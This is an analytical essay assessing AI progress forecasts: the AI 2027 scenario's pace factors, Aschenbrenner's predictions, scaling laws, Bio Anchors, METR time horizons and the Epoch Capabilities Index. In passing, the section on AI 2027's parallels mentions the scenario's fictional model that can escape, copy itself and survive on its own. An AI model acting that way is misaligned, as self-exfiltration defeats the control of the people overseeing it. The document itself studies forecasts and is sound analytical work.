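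The average therefore depends on how much weight each indicator gets. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors thought computing power less important than what AI can do with it, so they averaged within each category first and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Their reason is sensible, but the choice matters because at 84 per cent the takeoff would begin in May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65 per cent.

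The pace factor for the time horizon depends on which version of the forecast one grades. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph originally shared, which contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. A strict grader would use 0.66 because people saw that curve, but 1.04 is more useful for judging whether the forecasters understood the trend.

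Converting the *AI 2027* scenario into time horizons takes some guesswork. One of the project's models implies that AI on the scenario's schedule would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while a newer model by the same group implies about a year. These estimates differ by a factor of about 17, or four doublings, so AI could be well ahead of the scenario according to one model and well behind it according to the other.

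By the project's calculation, the lowest factor was 0.17, for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters say this was largely because their starting estimate was too high. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The forecasters later lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their old one for April. Uplift had been rising about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level.

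This is much closer to a fixed delay than to a wrong pace. At 0.17 of the predicted speed, the takeoff that the scenario predicts for January 2027 would start in the middle of 2035. With a fixed delay of nine months, it would start in October 2027. Averaging the 0.17 with the other factors lowers the overall figure and makes the rest of the scenario look slower than the evidence on uplift suggests.

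Lifland and his co-authors also changed the list of predictions between the two gradings. In August, they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and models that companies use internally. Old deadlines are weak evidence of the current pace, so there is a case for dropping them. But the rise from 65 to 75 per cent reflects both faster progress and a different set of questions, so it does not show how much AI progress had sped up.

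### Five months ahead

The most recent comparison gives a very different result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

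METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80 per cent of a doubling on a log scale. The scenario reaches that speedup five months later. Actual progress had therefore covered about 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace factor of 1.26. The factor for much the same subject had been 0.17 in February.

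The five-month figure compares only one quantity, so it doesn't replace the August figure of 75 per cent for the whole scenario. It also depends on a rough estimate. If the true speed-up were 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to check.

The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Their forecasts had already moved back and forth. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than the three had thought and new coding agents were impressive.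 By November, all three expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

The simple calculation from February, which put the start of takeoff in December 2027, now looks closer to their views than the more careful forecasts they held at the time. Those forecasts had medians of 2029 and the early 2030s for automated coding. The match may be a coincidence, because stretching a scenario by its past pace assumes that the pace will stay the same, and it has clearly changed since then.

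Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is accelerating but argues that METR's findings don't show what happens after AI takes over that research. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows within months. People who expect it to take much longer usually think that AI would need data from fields where collecting it is slow, and a faster pace inside an AI company does not show that they are wrong. They disagree with *AI 2027* about the shape of the curve, and no pace factor measured so far can settle that.

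### China did not wake up

The clearest miss among the events in *AI 2027* is its prediction that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring the country's AI companies into one national effort and prioritize acquiring computing power. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they would probably have heard by then if this had happened. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap. It put China's best models about six months behind America's, and the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested about four.

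The race among American companies was closer than the authors had predicted. They expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February judged the real lead to be two months at most. The smaller lead affects the rest of the plot, which depends on decisions made inside one dominant company. They also expected that company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026, and they don't think OpenAI or Anthropic has managed this.

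Their largest numerical error was on public attention, where the opinion poll they had chosen as a measure showed no increase. They think AI has become much more prominent in public life anyway, and wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but the poll is the measure they chose in advance.

Some events seem to have come early. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Its maintainer noticed that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Dangerous hacking and conflict between the government and AI companies had come sooner than predicted, while coding scores and computing power were mostly behind schedule. If that is right, the scenario had the order wrong, and slowing its whole timeline to match the benchmarks would make its dates for these risks, which were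 already too late, even later.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own, slower forecast to the original project, describes the main examples in *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In the AI 2027 scenario, a leading company keeps a powerful model to itself in January 2027. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about 40 organisations in April 2026, when it announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The scenario also has officials and managers push aside people who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to cross certain lines in its work for the Pentagon. A judge later blocked the decision.

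These parallels are striking but loose. The government targeted a whole company, whereas the scenario describes individuals losing their jobs. The timing of the hacking example depends on which passage of the scenario it is compared with. OpenBrain's model of late 2025 is already a good hacker because of its training in coding, and its model of January 2027 could also escape, copy itself and survive on its own. Mythos is a few months late if it matches the first model and most of a year early if it matches the second, though FutureSearch says it has not reached the second model's level. The claim that risks came first may be right, but it relies on a few such matches and on benchmarks that may have understated capabilities.

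### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made some of the same predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. He predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, an arms race with China and, eventually, a government project to build superintelligence.

*situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions. Three were on track in mid-2026: the growth of capabilities, the scaling of computing power and the amount companies were investing. Two were unresolved, two were too early to grade and one was wrong. He had predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fall further behind, but the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading closed models.

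Another evaluation, from March 2026, relied on an AI model for most of its analysis and identified a different prediction as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the evaluation put the best figure so far at $60 billion. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $100 billion in under six months, so he would have been late by a few months at most. His prediction that the distance between open and closed models would widen is a much more serious error, because a change of pace can't account for the narrow gap between them.

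The error about open models also weakens his argument about China. Aschenbrenner's arms race depends on American companies having secrets worth stealing, but some readers of the March evaluation argued that Chinese companies can catch up more cheaply by training on the outputs of American models. They also saw little sign of a large state effort, and one noted that the Chinese government had been holding up imports of Nvidia chips. China's government may be doing more in secret. On the public evidence, though, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predicted how companies would scale up AI better than they predicted how a rival government would respond.

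### Marking their own work

People who grade their own forecasts can choose which sentences count as predictions and how generously to read them. *AI 2027* partly answered this worry with a public spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result. The self-graded figure of 65 per cent in February was also lower than the 83 per cent implied by the outside check in 2025, and lower than the 75 to 80 per cent that one reader said he would have given. There is little sign of leniency in the grading of the numerical predictions.

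The qualitative predictions are more doubtful. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised several objections when the February grades came out. One pointed out that the scenario never defined "frequently" when it predicted that companies would update their models frequently, so almost any pace would have satisfied it. The same reader had taken the scenario to predict that a company would use its best model internally for months before release, and thought the real delay was closer to one month. Lifland agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

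Another critic objected to the claim that bioweapon capabilities were on track. The claim was based on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their danger ratings, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The studies behind the ratings also focused on how much AI helps novices, which is quite different from the substantial help to terrorists that the scenario describes.

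A third reader noticed a more basic problem with the project's judgment that its predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, were mostly correct. According to the project's own graph, Agent-1 should have an 80% time horizon of between a working week and a working month, and no real model was close to that. Real models could therefore fit the description of Agent-1 without being as capable. This makes "on pace" a weak verdict for a qualitative prediction, because a qualitative description of AI usually fits models of very different strength.

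Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* were also already true when the authors made them. One described how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules, and the authors admitted in their grading that it had been "an easy one". The grader of *What 2026 looks like* had dealt with this problem by scoring each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Every prediction that turned out wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The grading of *AI 2027* included no such scores, so its verdict that most qualitative predictions were on pace can't be compared with Kokotajlo's 19 out of 35.

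Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* may be harder to get right than his earlier scenario, even though it looks less far ahead, because it has to predict more changes in the technology, including large groups of AI agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and finally the intelligence explosion. The gradings of February and August 2026 cover only the part of the scenario in which people still do most of the research, so the harder predictions are still to come.

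## Did models based on computing power have the right form and the wrong constants?

Scenario writers choose a pace for AI progress, while other forecasters have tried to calculate it from the growth of computing power, or compute. They need to know how fast compute is growing, how much AI improves as compute grows, and how much improvement a particular ability requires. The second of these has the best evidence.

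### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some writers use perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss.

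In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes. They found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), of the amount of training data, and of compute. For compute, *C*, the formula is roughly

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. This is slow but very regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

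A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model on less data or a smaller one on more. The 2020 paper concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when *N* is proportional to compute raised to the power β/(α + β), which is one half if α and β are equal. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, and their three methods gave values between 0.46 and 0.50 for the power of compute.

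Both teams found power laws, but they gave developers different advice. Under the 2020 exponent, a developer with a thousand times more compute should train a model 155 times larger on only 6.5 times more data, while under an exponent of 0.5 both should grow 32 times. DeepMind had trained its Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 60 for Gopher, and was cheaper to run. Developers then began training smaller models on far more data.

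Like a wrong pace, a wrong exponent causes small errors in short extrapolations and larger errors in long ones. The two recommended model sizes differ by a factor of only 1.7 with ten times more compute, but by a factor of nearly five with a thousand times more.

### From loss to ability

Shortly after it began training GPT-4, its largest model at the time, OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the law was a power law plus a constant, fitted to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

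OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Larger models had been doing worse on another test, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

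Predicting a particular ability from loss is difficult partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with that ability. Another reason is that many tasks require a long run of correct steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it will finish 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it will finish 82 per cent of the time. A smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

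Recent attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues first predicted a model's loss on the answers to a test, then converted that loss to a score. Their predictions came within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but missed by about seven points, on average, on four others. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports that a simple power law relating compute to the logarithm of accuracy fits several popular benchmarks, provided that the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed.

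All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives figures from his post. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

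| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest index score. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with a loss of 0.279 each and index scores of 130, 133 and 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data, and that the models' capability scores come from different test settings. Neither problem is likely to explain a 22-point rise.

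### From loss to a date

A scaling law relates a model's loss to compute and contains no dates. Turning it into a timeline requires also forecasting how much compute developers will use and how well they will use it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking loss was essential to understanding AI progress (Pachocki, 2026).

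Loss has not fallen smoothly over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Progress on measures of capability sped up much less.

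The bend may have an ordinary explanation. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the delayed research at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the losses, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. If gw is right, the scaling law could have held throughout, even though the loss stayed flat for years.

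Pachocki also predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732. At the rate of improvement since February, the company would enter that range in early February 2027 and pass through it by the end of March. At the earlier rate, it would enter in mid-2028 and leave in the spring of 2029. Neither calculation shows what the capabilities will be, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

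### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, avoided loss altogether and went straight from compute to a date. Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her model puts this in the first year in which

*S* × *H* × *A* ≥ *R*

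*R* is the number of operations that training would take with 2020 methods. *S* is the largest sum anyone will spend on a single training run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. The left-hand side is effective compute.

Nobody knew *R*, so Cotra estimated it by several comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate, which she gave 5 per cent of the weight, was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest, which she gave 10 per cent, was the computation that all animal brains performed while ours evolved. Most of the rest went to estimates for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, which would need more training if it had to learn from tasks lasting years rather than seconds. This gave a probability for each possible value of *R*, and therefore a probability that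 transformative AI would be affordable by each year.

She projected the other three quantities from trends. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1 per cent of US GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

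### Thirty per cent or two hundred

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander asks why a forecast that was right about so much now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the model's rates with Epoch AI's data and projections. Crox mainly graded Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Bio Anchors, but the update and the original share most of their numbers.

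| Yearly growth | Cotra | Crox, from Epoch AI's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the total divided by the algorithmic rate. Crox's 3.6 is lower than the 4.8 times a year that Epoch AI gives for growth since 2020, perhaps because he also used projections for the next few years.)

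Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices. She didn't account for developers also making training runs longer, which explains some of the shortfall in compute. But on a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the total.

Over five years, the forecast rate of 1.3 times a year multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 3.7, while a rate of 3.0 multiplies it by 243, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 65. At a total growth rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute grows 65-fold in 1.8 years, so after five years the algorithmic error alone had put the model nearly two years behind.

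The delay keeps growing, so an error of two years by 2025 becomes an error of decades in the final date. Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs around twelve orders of magnitude more computing power than the largest training run of 2020. If computing power grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, this takes 22 years and gives a date of 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7, it takes 12 years and gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because her model assumes that spending grows more slowly after the mid-2020s. Davidson's update added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into that version, it gave 2030.

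Cotra took her algorithmic rate mainly from one study, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or efficiency multiplying by about 1.7 each year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3 because she reasoned that researchers improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on something as broad as transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of her error on a log scale. The rest came from the study's own rate, which was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, while methods at the frontier were still improving quickly.

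She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this weakness while arguing that the whole forecast depended on hardware continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that the model used single fixed numbers for uncertain rates, which made its range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

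### How fast do algorithms improve?

Three times a year is not a settled figure either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about six. Using a capability scale that links many benchmarks, they assumed that a model's capability is *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms. They first estimated *k* from families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They then measured how fast *b* was rising among the best models. Dividing that rise by *k* gives the yearly gain in efficiency as a logarithm:

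exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*, which is inside the exponential. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The estimates were a factor of 5 a year for the first, 4 for the second and 20 for the third. The range over all three is 1 to 50. Cotra's 1.3 is just inside that range, so this study alone would not justify rejecting her figure.

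Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried a more direct method. They took publicly known training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a total gain of about 44 times, or a factor of 1.9 per year. This rate is much closer to Hernandez and Brown's estimate than to that of Ho and colleagues.

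Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Some improvements pay off only in large runs, which Davidson (2026) illustrates with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A change to a model's design might save 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many improvements behave like this, small experiments will give lower estimates of the rate of improvement than frontier runs will, and both can be correct. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test anything else.

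Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 support the higher estimates. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2026 model that used just under 10²⁶ would therefore have needed less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. At a growth rate of 4.8 times a year, compute would have increased about 110-fold over those three years.

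Observers who overestimate a model's compute by a factor of three will underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by the same factor. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but he halved his estimate of the computing capacity behind them as soon as Anthropic published its figures. He also pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

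### What is left of the model

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a calculation like Cotra's was bound to fail because new kinds of AI would appear that nobody could describe as a gain in efficiency. Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten that this has not happened. He sees one bend in the trend since 2020, when models began to reason at length before answering, and considers it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. On this view, Bio Anchors, like P's forecast, had a sound form but got one rate badly wrong. Growth in effective compute had a pace factor of about 1.9, measured on a log scale.

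A weakness of the form is that it treats compute and algorithms as separate trends, even though researchers need compute to test new ideas. If compute had stopped growing in 2021, the formula would still have predicted that algorithms would improve at the usual rate. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, but would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This weakness hasn't mattered so far, because compute has grown as algorithms have improved, but it would matter if chips or electricity ran short.

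Nobody can yet check *R*, the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. METR's time horizons are evidence against Cotra's lowest estimates for a brain-sized network, since models already handle most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. Alexander is encouraged that the corrected model gives 2030, close to what many people in the field now expect. But those people have seen the same trends, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the requirement is right. Faster growth has made errors in *R* less important. If Cotra's figure is a thousand times too low, the predicted date is 5.4 years later at the growth she expected and 2.9 years later at growth of 10.7 times a year.

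## Did extrapolated capability trends hold?

Bio Anchors needed estimates of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to give a date. A forecaster can avoid all three by measuring capability directly for a few years and extending the trend. The two best-known trends of this kind are in METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### From human times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. A task's length, *t*, is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The curve that METR fits to each AI model's results, from six attempts at each task, is a logistic one:

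*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task of length *t*, *h* is its 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵝ is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

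A few careless failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100 per cent.

### One hour to twelve

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. It had a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. At their doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, the best model's horizon would reach 3.2 hours by early February 2026 and 9.6 hours by the end of 2026.

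Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled 3.6 times in just under a year, compared with 1.7 times under the original trend, which is a pace factor of 2.1. The original trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the pace factor could be anything from 1.4 to 3.6.

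Before METR published its revised figures in January 2026, other estimates had suggested that the trend was getting steeper. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
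| 2025, to August | 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2019 to 2025, revised | 196 days | METR |
| 2023 to 2025, revised | 131 days (107 to 161) | METR |
| 2024 to 2025, revised | 89 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 | 97 days | calculated from their horizons |

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time used. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the 50% horizon grows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level, it reaches 167 hours in May 2029 with a doubling time of 207 days, in October 2027 with 131 days, and in December 2026 with 89 days.

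METR could not have checked the last of these dates with its old tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks needing judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

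METR's original tasks all had clear success criteria that a computer could check. The trend therefore held, and steepened, for that kind of work. Hardly any of the tasks required judgment, so the trend did not show that AI's judgment would lag behind.

### A firmer slope than level

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although some times come from only a few people and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

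The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average professional, and METR would have underestimated both recent models' horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

A second problem is that the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

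GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and the best models had risen above the flat stretch by early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in those two years was therefore probably an artifact of how the horizon is measured. The rise from one hour to twelve happened above the flat stretch, so Fithian's finding does not explain it.

The evidence is thinner outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though much of the data was less reliable. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons themselves were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can use the shape of the software trend for another field but can't assume the horizons will be of similar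 length.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons that others had extrapolated from the ECI with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling.

A constant gap of that size would be a fixed delay, but Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which means AI was also improving more slowly on real work. However, METR's tasks are self-contained, and someone new to a project could attempt them, while research inside a company depends on unwritten context. Both sets of figures could be correct for their own kind of task, but it would be a mistake to use METR's line to predict when AI can do a company's research.

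### One number for each model

The ECI covers more kinds of task. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who give each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, would score 33 per cent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 88 per cent.

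The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs a score on every benchmark, because models with scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one put the two on the same scale. To fix that scale, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with larger units.

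Because the index is a single number, it can show that a forecast got the scale of progress wrong, but not that it got the order in which abilities would advance wrong. For example, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Between 2023 and 2025 the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. To test whether this trend could be used as a forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately picked an unfavorable cutoff, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model.

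A search for a bend in the line also found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast that extended the earlier slope would have had a pace factor of nearly 2. The bend on its own is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because the same procedure found one 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

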